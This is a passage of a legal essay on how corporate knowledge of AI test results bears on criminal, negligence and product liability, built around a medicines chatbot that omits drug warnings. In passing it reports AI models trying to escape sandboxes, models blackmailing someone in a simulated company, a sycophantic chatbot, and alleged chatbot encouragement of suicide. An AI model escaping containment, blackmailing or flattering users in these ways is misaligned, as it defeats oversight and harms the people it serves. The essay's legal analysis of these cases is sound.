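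Even so, the rule would not help the prosecution in the chatbot case. It makes the company guilty when a senior manager has committed an offence, so one manager must satisfy every part of the offence. The head of product released the chatbot but did not know the result, so the danger was not obvious to a competent person with the same information. The head of safety knew the result but did not release anything. Neither has committed the offence, and the Act does not combine one manager's knowledge with the other's decision to release.

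The outcome would change if the head of safety had signed the release or had told the head of product about the failures. It would also change if the head of product had suspected a bad result and asked the team not to send it, since that would be wilful blindness. In a company with a proper approval process, someone senior will usually have seen the evaluation. The new rule may therefore cover many ordinary cases but miss the companies with the worst internal communication.

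### Combining what employees know

American federal courts go further. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above that amount and did not. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew in the course of their jobs, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The appeal court approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide information among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

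The chatbot firm would know its test result under this doctrine, but a court would hardly need the doctrine, because the safety team had the whole result and American law commonly attributes to a company what an employee learns within the scope of the job. The collective doctrine matters when no employee knows all the relevant facts. One team might know that the chatbot omits 2% of warnings, a pharmacist on the staff might know that a particular combination can kill, and the sales department might know that thousands of users ask about it every month. Together these facts could make the danger obvious, even if the part each employee saw looked harmless.

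That is also the weakness of the doctrine. It can create a guilty company from entirely innocent employees, none of whom had any reason to ask the others. In 2010 a federal appeal court in Washington refused to use combined knowledge in this way in a fraud case against Science Applications International Corporation. English criminal courts have also been unwilling to add together the faults of several people. After the Southall rail crash, the Court of Appeal held in 2000 that a train company could not be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence unless an identified person was guilty too. (Parliament later created a separate offence of corporate manslaughter.)

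The hybrid standard needs a narrower rule, which attributes only one fact, the test result, to the company that released the system. The court judges the danger by an objective standard, so it does not have to assemble a guilty mind from several employees. A statute could provide that a developer is treated as knowing any test result known to a person whose job includes evaluating the system or approving its release. This would apply the reasoning in *Meridian* without leaving judges to guess what Parliament intended. A casual remark in an engineer's chat messages would not count unless it reached one of those people.

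The company appointed the safety team and decided to whom it should report, so it can easily prevent test results from failing to reach directors. This weakens any objection directors may have that it is unfair to convict the company for a result they never saw. Parliament could also allow a defence for a company whose sound reporting system was deliberately evaded by an employee, much like the due-diligence defences in the Automated Vehicles Act. The rule would apply only to the company, and individual managers would still be judged on what they knew.

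Knowledge would not cover records that nobody had read. One of the four incidents in Anthropic's assessment happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that included this incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. For seven months, the company held a complete record of the incident, but it seems nobody there knew what the record contained. That should not count as knowledge, although a claimant could argue that the company should have looked sooner. The question is harder when an automated reviewer flags a hazard in a report that no employee opens. The English rules all depend on what some human being knew, so a statute would have to say whether delivering the report to the responsible person is enough. It probably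 should be, because otherwise a developer could avoid knowledge by leaving its alerts unread.

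## Negligence law and the defendant who knows more than others

If someone injured by the medicines chatbot sued in England today, the court could count the private test result against the firm. In negligence cases, English judges have long compared a defendant with a reasonable person who has the same extra knowledge. They developed this rule in claims by injured workers, without a statute like the knowledge clause.

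### Employers with greater than average knowledge

The leading case is *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968). Mineral oil soaked a factory worker's clothes every day over a long period, and he died of cancer of the scrotum. His employer knew that the oil could cause this cancer but had not warned its workers or arranged regular medical examinations. Mr Justice Swanwick found the company negligent. He compared its conduct with that of a reasonable and prudent employer, in the light of what the defendant "knows or ought to know". An employer could usually follow a common practice that had caused no accidents, but an employer with "greater than average knowledge of the risks" might have to take more than the usual precautions.

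The words "knows or ought to know" correspond roughly to the two parts of section 2A(3), but the civil test goes further because an employer sometimes ought to find out. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers*, a 1984 case about deafness in shipyards, Mr Justice Mustill held that employers could be negligent for failing to seek out facts that were "not in themselves obvious". He added that courts should be slow to blame an employer for not "ploughing a lone furrow". In *Strong*, the driver could not be convicted over the car's corrosion because it was visible only from underneath. A civil court could ask whether a reasonable buyer would have paid someone to look there.

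Knowing about a risk does not in itself make a defendant negligent. Swanwick's prudent employer weighs the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the effectiveness, cost and inconvenience of the precautions. American courts use much the same factors. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) Torts* is a summary of the common law by a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, which courts often follow but need not. Its section 3, which H2O's *Breach of Duty* quotes for law students, lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of reducing the risk. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. A defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if

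B < P × L

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm.

Suppose again that one missing warning in 500 leads to an injury, so that the chatbot injures about two people a month. If the average injury costs the victim £50,000, the expected loss is £100,000 a month. Suppose the firm could, for £15,000 a month, add an ordinary program that looks up each pair of drugs in a database. If the program caught nine in ten of the missing warnings, it would prevent £90,000 of harm a month. A firm that knew the failure rate and did not install the program would probably be negligent.

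English judges make the same kind of comparison, though they rarely put figures on each side. A 2% failure rate is one of the things they weigh, so they do not have to decide whether statistics alone can make a danger obvious.

### The same noise in different factories

In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011), decided by the UK Supreme Court, workers from knitting factories in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire sued their employers over hearing loss. The main issue was when the employers should have protected them from noise between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 government code set a limit of 90 decibels for an eight-hour day, but warned that this would not remove all risk.

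The trial judge held that an employer with average knowledge could rely on the code until the late 1980s. But he held that Pretty Polly and Meridian, which belonged to the Courtaulds group, should have acted by the start of 1985, because by early 1983 their managers understood that noise below 90 decibels could damage some workers' hearing. Courtaulds had opposed a European plan for a lower limit because of the expense, not because it thought the noise was harmless. An internal Pretty Polly memorandum of December 1982 listed the risk of hearing damage from noise at 85 decibels as 1% after five years and 10% after 40.

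Mrs Baker had worked for 18 years in noise of about 85 decibels and had lost some of her hearing. The judge would have awarded her £5,000, but she lost because her employer had only average knowledge. Someone with the same injury from the same noise at Pretty Polly could have recovered damages for the harm done after the start of 1985. The two people who share a corroded car get different verdicts for the same reason. (None of the claimants from the better-informed companies proved that noise at work had damaged their hearing, so the earlier date did not help them.)

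The judge admitted that it was "not attractive" for employers with safety departments to be worse off than those that "wallow in relative ignorance", but he thought this was inevitable under a test that depends on what each employer understood.

Lord Mance disagreed when the case reached the Supreme Court. He accepted that a company should face a higher standard if its extra resources or diligence produced fresh knowledge. But he thought these two companies had learned nothing new. The figures in Pretty Polly's table, for example, came from a published international standard. The companies had merely formed a different view from other employers about what precautions to take. Lord Dyson did not share this opinion, so it lacked a majority, and the court restored the trial judge's dates.

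Lord Mance drew much the same distinction as the driving cases do between circumstances and opinions, but his view did not prevail, so the distinction is less firm in negligence. Suppose two developers read the same published research on chatbots that give medical advice, and only one concludes that its product needs better safeguards. In a driving case, the jury would ignore that conclusion as an opinion. In a negligence case, it might raise the standard of care for the developer that reached it. The chatbot firm's 40 failures would count under either approach, because they were new information that only the firm had.

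*Baker* also shows how official guidance can protect a defendant. The trial judge found that none of the companies had asked which workers were at risk or how great the risk was. But the judge held that companies with average knowledge did not have to ask while the code was the accepted standard. AI developers could make a similar argument if regulators published an acceptable failure rate for medicines chatbots. Until then, the firm might argue that occasional mistakes are what Mustill called an "inescapable feature of the industry", but that argument would fail if a cheap database check could catch most of them.

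### Skill as well as knowledge

Section 12 of the American Law Institute's Restatement treats knowledge or skills exceeding those of most others as "circumstances" for the court to consider in deciding whether the defendant behaved as a reasonably careful person would. Section 2A(3) also refers to "circumstances", but in *Bannister* the Court of Appeal held that the word does not cover a driver's skill.

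English judges have also separated skill from knowledge in claims against professionals. In *Wimpey Construction v Poole* (1984), a dispute over the design of a quay wall, Mr Justice Webster accepted that a court should judge professionals in the light of what they actually knew, but not that unusually high skill raised the standard.

Parliament chose a different rule for company directors. Under section 174 of the Companies Act 2006, a director must show the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person with the general knowledge, skill and experience reasonably expected of someone doing the director's job, plus any more that the director actually has. A finance director who is also a chartered accountant must therefore read the accounts as an accountant would. A finance director who cannot follow a balance sheet is still held to the standard expected of the job.

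Section 214 of the Insolvency Act 1986 contains a similar test for directors who keep trading when they should have realised that their company could not avoid insolvency. A court can order them to contribute to the company's assets. In *Re Produce Marketing Consortium* (1989), the directors of a failing fruit importer received its annual accounts many months late. The judge treated them as knowing what timely accounts would have shown, and ordered them to pay £75,000. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend itself by saying it had postponed an evaluation until after release.

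Taking a defendant's skill into account makes more sense for directors than it did in the police driving cases. Officers such as Milton wanted their skill to excuse driving that would be dangerous for anyone else, whereas a director's skill can only add to what the law expects. A rule for AI developers could work the same way. A company whose researchers were unusually good at tracing the causes of a model's failures would have to use that ability, but could not offer it as an excuse for a dangerous release.

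The directors' tests are only a model for such a rule. They protect the company and its creditors, so an injured patient could not sue under either section. The phrase "general knowledge" also describes a person's background rather than particular facts, such as 40 failures in 2,000 conversations, so a statute for developers would need to mention both kinds of knowledge.

| Test | Does the defendant's extra knowledge count? | Does exceptional skill count? | Can failing to investigate a hidden danger be a fault? |
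|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous driving | Yes | No | Only if the driver suspected it |
| Negligence in England | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Section 12 of the American Restatement | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the general law of negligence |
| Company directors | Yes | Yes, but only to raise the standard | Yes |

### The Taskforce's statement on AI

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement applies ordinary negligence principles to AI. Its six named drafters consulted eight outside experts, and the taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The law firm Mills & Reeve quotes the drafters' warning that the statement "is not intended to be legal advice".

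The drafters use the example of a radiologist's software to explain when an application developer owes a duty of care. According to A&O Shearman, the developer may owe one to patients if it "knew, or should have known" that errors were likely to exist, to be hard for radiologists to detect and to cause harm. The firm behind the medicines chatbot fits this description well. Its test had revealed the errors, and a missing warning is very hard for patients to notice because they don't know one was needed.

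Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that the drafters cite *Hollis v Dow Corning*, a 1995 Canadian case, for this example. Dow Corning made breast implants and had received reports of unexplained ruptures, but it did not tell surgeons about them in time. The Supreme Court of Canada held the company liable to a patient whose implant had ruptured, without requiring her to prove that her surgeon would have passed the warning on to her. If a pharmacy chain offered the medicines chatbot, a patient could argue by analogy that the developer should have told the chain about the 40 failures.

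Foundation models are harder because people can use them for almost anything. The drafters think that the developer of such a model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, but may owe one where a foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm. The developer's private test results could decide whether a use counts as foreseeable. A company that had tested its general-purpose model on questions about medicines could hardly argue that such questions were unforeseeable.

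The developer's knowledge can therefore matter at two stages. Lord Mance pointed out in *Baker* that an employer always owes its workers a duty of care, so its knowledge affects only what it must do to fulfil that duty. An AI developer's knowledge may also help to establish that it owes a duty. The drafters think that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the type of failure difficult to predict. A developer that had seen the same failure in its own tests would lose that argument.

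A&O Shearman points to the drafters' view that a developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has previously issued updates to deal with risks. The firm thinks the danger of being sued for not fixing products will usually outweigh any penalty this creates for companies that do fix them.

Claimants may also get some help with proof. Mandagere notes that when a defendant's breach of duty has made something hard to prove, a court may treat the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. The authority is *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), in which a shipping company had failed to measure the noise its crew worked in. A court might take the same approach to a developer that breached a duty to test a system or keep records of its outputs.

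### Autonomous acts

An AI system can also cause harm by doing something nobody told it to do. Pinsent Masons quotes the drafters' conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for such acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The drafters compare the system to a child, since a parent who carelessly leaves a child with matches cannot usually escape liability by arguing that the child chose to light one.

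Liability under this conclusion still depends on fault, because the claimant must prove that the developer was careless. The comparison with children concerns only causation, and means that the system's "decision" does not break the chain between a careless act and the injury. Private evaluations can make an autonomous act foreseeable. After the tests in which Claude models tried to leave their sandboxes, Anthropic could not plausibly claim that an escape was an unforeseeable kind of act. A claimant would still have to show what a reasonable developer would have done about that risk.

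### Whose view of "obviously dangerous"?

The drafters are much less willing to hold a developer liable when a criminal misuses its system. They think liability is unlikely unless the AI was "obviously dangerous", or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable.

The wording resembles the driving test, but the published summaries do not explain to whom the danger must be obvious. The standard could be what is obvious to the public, to a reasonable developer with public information, or to a reasonable developer who also knows what the defendant knew.

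The public's view would be a poor guide to what counts as "obviously dangerous". The drafters compare AI developers with knife manufacturers, who know that some customers will commit crimes with their products but are not generally liable for those crimes. Everyone can see that a knife is dangerous, so if danger that is plain to the public were enough, the manufacturers would be liable, contrary to the drafters' intention. "Obviously dangerous" must therefore mean more than "obviously able to hurt someone". Freshfields more sensibly connects the phrase with the absence of suitable safeguards or controls.

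Whether safeguards are suitable often depends on private information. Suppose a developer advertises a filter that stops its model from helping with cyberattacks, but its own testers can bypass the filter in half their attempts. The model would look safe to an outsider, but a competent developer with the test results would see an obvious danger. Other parts of the statement favour judging the model as that developer would. It says it is "not impossible" that a developer could be responsible for creating a "source of danger" if it released a system without suitable safeguards and knew that misuse could cause certain types of harm. *Stokes* also supports this approach, because a defendant who knows more may have to take greater precautions.

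A&O Shearman doubts that the comparison with knives is strong enough, because misuse of an AI model could cause far more serious and widespread harm. The firm still expects successful claims to be very rare, partly because English courts are reluctant to impose a duty towards an unlimited group of people.

The phrase would not affect the patient who receives no warning from the medicines chatbot, because nobody has misused the chatbot. That patient needs to show only that the harm was foreseeable and that a reasonable firm would have prevented it.

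### Should American courts relax foreseeability?

In many American states, foreseeability helps to decide whether the defendant owed a duty. This is usually a question for the judge, who can dismiss the claim before a jury hears any evidence. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, fears that developers will use this stage to defeat claims about AI agents by describing each accident so narrowly that nobody could have predicted it. In one of his examples, an agent that schedules hospital operations wrongly gives a heart patient a low priority, and the patient dies. The family will describe the risk as a scheduling error, whereas the developer will describe it as an obscure sequence of calculations that had never occurred before.

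Abungu responds by defining foreseeable harm by category. At the duty stage, judges would accept that AI agents working with little or no human supervision may injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment, without asking whether anyone could have foreseen the particular accident. They would leave the more detailed questions for breach and for proximate cause, the American test of whether the harm is closely enough connected to the breach. His proposal covers personal injury but not purely financial loss.

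He justifies this by pointing to what he calls "abstraction choices". Developers choose to build systems that perform well but are hard to understand, and then choose to let those systems act without supervision. He thinks it would be unfair to let developers escape liability because of unpredictability that results from their own engineering decisions.

This argument is stronger for autonomy than for opacity. A developer can choose whether its model may change a hospital's schedule without asking anyone. It often cannot choose an equally capable model that is easy to understand, because nobody knows how to build one. Its choice may be between releasing an opaque model and releasing none. That could still justify a duty, but only because the developer knowingly released something unpredictable, not because it rejected a clearer design.

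Some courts may not need the reform. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) favours targeted refinements to existing law and, as Abungu reports, thinks negligence can apply as long as a reasonable developer could have foreseen the category of harm. English courts already take a similar approach. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* raises the more basic objection that software has driven American innovation for two decades while largely escaping tort liability, and that extending this liability could bring its dynamism to a "dramatic halt". Abungu's proposal partly limits that danger, because a claimant who established a duty would still have to prove carelessness.

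Even under present law, a developer whose own tests had revealed a hazard would struggle to argue that the resulting injury was unforeseeable. But the claimant may not know about the tests when the case begins, and American claimants usually obtain a company's internal documents only if their claim survives an early request to dismiss it. Abungu's rule would make dismissal at the duty stage less likely, so it could help claimants obtain the test results that prove their case.

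### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives a qualified defence of negligence for foundation models, whereas most academic writing on AI liability favours some alternative. These models can act as chatbots, tools or agents in almost any field, and negligence is general enough to cover all these uses. It also allows courts to consider benefits that the developer cannot charge for. A medicines chatbot might prevent many injuries by giving correct warnings, but its developer would receive little of the value. If the developer had to pay for every injury the chatbot caused, regardless of fault, it might withdraw the chatbot even if it did more good than harm.

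Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. Courts would expand the duty of care to cover some economic and emotional injuries, where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. They would also adopt the "malfunction doctrine" from American product liability law. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

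This doctrine would help victims who cannot obtain a developer's private results. If an agent blackmailed someone, as some models did in the simulated company, the victim would not need to identify the error in the agent's training. The doctrine is harder to apply to the medicines chatbot. A patient could legitimately expect a warning about a fatal combination of drugs, but perhaps not a chatbot that never makes a mistake.

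Supporters of strict liability could object that juries will start to treat every serious malfunction as proof of carelessness, in which case it would be simpler to abolish the fault requirement. Developers could object that even a careful company cannot yet prevent all misbehaviour. Both objections have some force. But the doctrine would only allow the case to reach a jury, and the developer could still win by showing that it had taken reasonable care, often with its evaluations as the best evidence.

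Ramakrishnan also identifies a problem that changes to the liability rules cannot solve. The prospect of being sued gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose poorly understood risks, although society relies heavily on them to do both. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for regulation before release, with government bodies or credible independent experts checking that developers investigate risks properly.

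### Lawsuits that allege internal knowledge

Plaintiffs in several American lawsuits accuse a developer of ignoring its own information. In *Raine v OpenAI*, filed in the California Superior Court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued, and that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT advised him more than 100 times to consult crisis resources.

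Knowledge of the flagged messages would differ from knowledge of the chatbot firm's test result, because the messages concerned one identifiable user who was apparently in danger at the time. OpenAI would not have had to estimate a risk from statistics. But if no employee saw the flags, it is debatable whether OpenAI "knew" about them. That question could decide the case under the driving test. In negligence the parents can avoid it by arguing that a reasonable company with such a system would have made sure somebody acted on its warnings.

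*Shamblin v OpenAI*, filed in the same state that November, is closer to the chatbot example. The parents of a 23-year-old man who killed himself allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. If the warnings came from tests, a court would have to consider what those tests measured. Warnings that were only employees' opinions would matter less under the dangerous-driving test than they might in negligence.

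State attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026. When a state claims that a company misled the public about a product's safety, a bad private test result could be evidence for that claim, even if a court thought releasing the product was reasonable.

The claims in these lawsuits are allegations, and an early ruling in the claimant's favour would not prove them. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of his mother's claims to proceed in May 2025. At that stage an American judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

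### What the driving test would change

Negligence already lets a court consider a developer's private results, so the knowledge clause would add little to a civil claim. The rest of the dangerous-driving test would make the patient's case harder, because the patient would have to prove that the danger was obvious, not just that it was foreseeable and that a reasonable firm would have prevented it. Under *Roberts and George*, carelessly failing to run tests would not be enough.

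The driving test would help claimants in one respect. Under the vehicle route, a driver who knows that the brakes are failing cannot argue that repairs were too expensive or that other drivers neglect their brakes too. A developer sued in negligence could make both kinds of argument. But when a danger is serious enough to be obvious, a reasonable company would nearly always fix the fault or delay the release, so the claimant would probably win in negligence anyway.

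The test would make more difference in criminal law. A claimant in negligence must prove that the developer owed them a duty and that its carelessness caused them harm. A driver can commit dangerous driving without hitting anyone, and the prosecution need not prove a duty to a particular victim. If Parliament created a similar offence of releasing an obviously dangerous AI system, the state could prosecute the chatbot firm before any patient took the two drugs together. But it would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the danger would have been obvious to a competent developer who knew about the 40 failures.

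## Product liability and strict liability

In a negligence claim over the medicines chatbot, the court would judge how the firm behaved. In a product liability claim, the patient must instead show that the chatbot itself was unsafe and that this caused the injury. The firm's knowledge matters only if the firm raises a particular defence or the patient complains that the firm gave no warning.

### The Consumer Protection Act 1987

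Under Part 1 of the Act, a producer must pay for death, personal injury and some damage to private property if a defect in its product caused them. A product is defective when it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. Judges consider how the producer marketed it, what instructions and warnings came with it, how people could be expected to use it and when the producer supplied it. Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU* explains that UK courts assess the risk at the time of supply, without hindsight.

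Section 4(1)(e) of the Act also contains a development risks defence. To rely on it, the producer must prove that a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time.

This defence covers unknown hazards, not known ones that are hard to avoid. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), more than 100 patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that a small proportion of donated blood carried the infection, but for some of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. Mr Justice Burton held that a producer that knew of the risk could not use the defence, even if nobody could find the infection in a particular bag. The chatbot firm is in a similar position, because it knows that about one conversation in 50 goes wrong but not which ones.

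The patient can use the Act only if the chatbot is a "product", which the Act defines as goods or electricity. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a contract case, an appeal judge suggested that a disk containing a program was goods but that the program alone was not. On that view, whether the Act covers software could depend on how the customer received it. A&O Shearman reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also doubts that the Act covers software alone. A patient who used the chatbot on a website would therefore probably have to sue in negligence.

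This may change. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act, and its terms of reference, *Product Liability* (2025), describe the present law as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. A public consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027, according to the project's web page, *Product liability*. The Commission provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products however the customer receives them. Courts could also presume a defect where proof is exceptionally difficult, though the producer could rebut the presumption. The existing defences would stay, with updates for digital products.

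The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to legislate, so the law is unlikely to change before 2028. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the government also plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the Commission's work.

### The new European Directive

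The 1987 Act implemented a 1985 European directive, which the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces. Member states must write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply to products placed on the market from that day. The original text, as summarised in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026". The old directive covered only products placed on the market before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap without postponing the deadline.

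If a country misses the deadline, claimants there may have to wait for the new rights. A directive binds governments, so an injured person cannot enforce it directly against a private company. The national court would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and the claimant might be able to sue the state for its delay.

The Directive expressly counts software as a product, although it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. More than one company can be liable for the same defect. If a pharmacy chain sold the medicines chatbot under its own name, the chain would count as a manufacturer even though it had never seen the test result. A company that had supplied a model for the chatbot could also be liable if the fault came from that model. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original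 manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also counts as a manufacturer, so someone who fine-tunes a model could take on this liability.

The firm might argue that its chatbot gave bad information but was not itself a defective product. The Directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, and the EU's Court of Justice had already made a similar distinction in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the mistake did not make the printed newspaper defective.

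The medicines chatbot differs from a newspaper, which can be sound as a printed object even if it contains a false sentence. The chatbot's software generates the advice, and the firm built it to give correct warnings, so it malfunctions if it omits a vital one. That should be enough to bring the patient's claim within the Directive, although courts have not yet ruled on the point.

### How an injured patient would prove a defect

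Suppose the firm launches the chatbot in Ireland in 2027 and a patient there is injured. The patient must prove that the chatbot was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. They probably have their medical records and a transcript of the conversation, but they do not know about the 40 failures.

Article 9 of the European Union's Directive helps the patient obtain the test result. Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. If the firm does not comply, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.

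A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage. The malfunction presumption doesn't fit the chatbot well, because an answer without a warning may look normal. But if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the disputed point is likely, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both. The firm can rebut any of these presumptions.

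A 2% failure rate would not automatically make the chatbot defective, since nobody is entitled to expect perfection. The court would consider all the circumstances, including the intended users' needs and, for a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so. The patient could argue that preventing dangerous drug combinations was the main purpose of the chatbot's warnings. The private result would help show how unsafe the chatbot was, but the patient would not have to prove that anyone at the firm had read it.

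The firm could still plead the Directive's version of the development risks defence, which depends on what was discoverable when the product went on the market and while it remained under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates keeps that control, so a developer running a chatbot on its own servers cannot rely only on what was discoverable on launch day. Member states may remove the defence for particular categories of product if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it at all under the old directive, and the new one lets countries keep such rules.

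### When only the producer knows

Suppose the firm pleads that defence. Before the launch, it had discovered the chatbot's fault but told nobody. No journal had described the fault, no regulator had warned about it and no competitor knew of it. Can the firm argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered?

The leading case is *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), which the Court of Justice decided in 1997. The European Commission complained that the British Act, by basing the defence on what a producer could be "expected" to discover, had turned strict liability into something close to negligence. The court dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British judges would interpret the Act in that way. The court also explained what the defence in the 1985 directive meant.

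The court held that the test depends on the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge, not on the industry's usual practice. What a particular producer knew or could have known is irrelevant, because the law presumes that every producer is informed of the objective state of knowledge. But that knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court on the case, said that a single scientist's warning can be enough to defeat the defence, even if most experts disagree. He looked to the information circulating in the scientific community, but allowed for its realistic chances of reaching producers. He contrasted research published in an international English-language journal with similar research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal that did not circulate outside the region. It would be unreasonable, he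 said, to expect a European manufacturer to know about the Chinese-language research.

Recital 51 of the new Directive adopts much the same test. It refers to the most advanced objective knowledge that was accessible, not to what the company actually knew.

Read literally, this could help the firm, because its result never circulated among scientists and the court must disregard what the firm itself knew. In the blood case, Mr Justice Burton suggested that unpublished research kept inside one company's laboratory might be a better modern example of inaccessible knowledge than the Manchurian journal. A company that suppressed its own research could then claim that the defect was undiscoverable.

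This argument confuses the defect with the knowledge needed to discover it. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether it was public knowledge. The firm found the missing warnings by holding 2,000 conversations and comparing the answers with known drug interactions. Any competent company could have done the same with published information. The firm's private result is good evidence that the defect was discoverable, so the defence should fail. It should also fail under the British wording, because a producer of medicines chatbots could be expected to check whether they give the necessary warnings.

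The answer is less clear if the firm used a secret method. Suppose its researchers invented a way of examining a model's internal activity and found a rare fault that no published technique could have revealed. Only the firm had the knowledge needed to discover the fault. On the literal reading, that knowledge was inaccessible, so the firm can use the defence.

A court could avoid this result by asking to whom the knowledge had to be accessible. The Manchurian example protects a manufacturer from blame for research it had no realistic chance of finding, and a company does not need that protection from research in its own files. On this reading, the rule against considering actual knowledge prevents a producer from pleading ignorance, but does not allow one that knew about a defect to claim that it did not.

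The second reading is better because it fits the purpose of the defence, which is to spare producers from paying for hazards they could not have discovered. The wording of Recital 51 counts against this reading, because it excludes the company's actual knowledge and makes no exception for a company that knew more than everyone else. *Commission v United Kingdom* does not settle the matter, because the court was considering producers that might know too little.

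The knowledge clause in the dangerous-driving test does not have this difficulty, because it expressly makes the accused's knowledge relevant. The table compares the two rules, assuming that the danger would be obvious to a competent developer who knew about the fault.

| Situation | Can the producer use the development risks defence? | Could the developer be liable under the driving test? |
|---|---|---|
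| Ordinary tests would reveal the fault, and the developer ran them | No | Yes |
| Ordinary tests would reveal the fault, but nobody ran them | No | Usually not, unless the developer suspected the fault and chose not to check |
| Only the developer's secret method could reveal the fault, and it used that method | Uncertain | Yes |
| Nobody had a method that could reveal the fault | Yes | No |

For most private test results, the two rules lead to the same outcome. They differ most when a developer has not run an ordinary test, because product liability covers careless ignorance and the dangerous-driving test mostly does not. Legislators could easily close the remaining gap, the secret method, by barring a producer from using the defence if it knew about the defect. The Law Commission's proposal to update the existing defences gives Britain an opportunity to do so.

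### Failure to warn in the United States

American product liability law comes mainly from state courts, and in many states the producer's knowledge matters more. Courts usually distinguish three kinds of defect: a departure from the intended design, an unsafe design, and the lack of an adequate warning. In a typical warning claim, the injured person must show that the producer "knew or should have known" of the danger.

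In *Anderson v Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a producer is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk was known or knowable. Whether a risk was knowable depends on the best scientific knowledge available when the producer made and distributed the product. In an earlier asbestos case, *Borel v Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeal court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert, keep up with scientific discoveries and test its products.

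This rule counts any extra knowledge the producer had, as does the English negligence test of what a defendant "knows or ought to know", so the secret-method puzzle does not arise. Under *Borel*, a producer should also know what proper testing would have revealed.

The obviousness of a danger helps to convict a driver but can protect an American producer, who generally need not warn users about dangers that are obvious to them, such as the sharpness of a knife. Patients cannot see that the chatbot leaves out warnings, which strengthens the case for telling them about the omissions.

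The patient must still show that a better warning would have prevented the injury. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" might satisfy some juries, but it gives patients little idea of the risk. If they had been told that the chatbot missed one dangerous combination in 50 tests, they might have gone to a pharmacist. Many states help claimants by presuming that people would have followed an adequate warning.

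Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, describe how such a case could look to a jury. The claimants obtain the company's internal design discussions, test data and early drafts of its safety wording, then argue that the company knew people would trust its system and released it quickly anyway. The lawyers warn that disclaimers and licence terms may offer little protection by that stage.

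### Is AI a product in American law?

Some American courts are treating digital systems as products, but the question is unsettled. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc notes that one state classified an online gambling application as a product and another did not. She also identifies a difficulty in applying product liability to AI, because it normally deals with a fixed condition, such as a cracked wheel, and an AI system exhibits "behavior".

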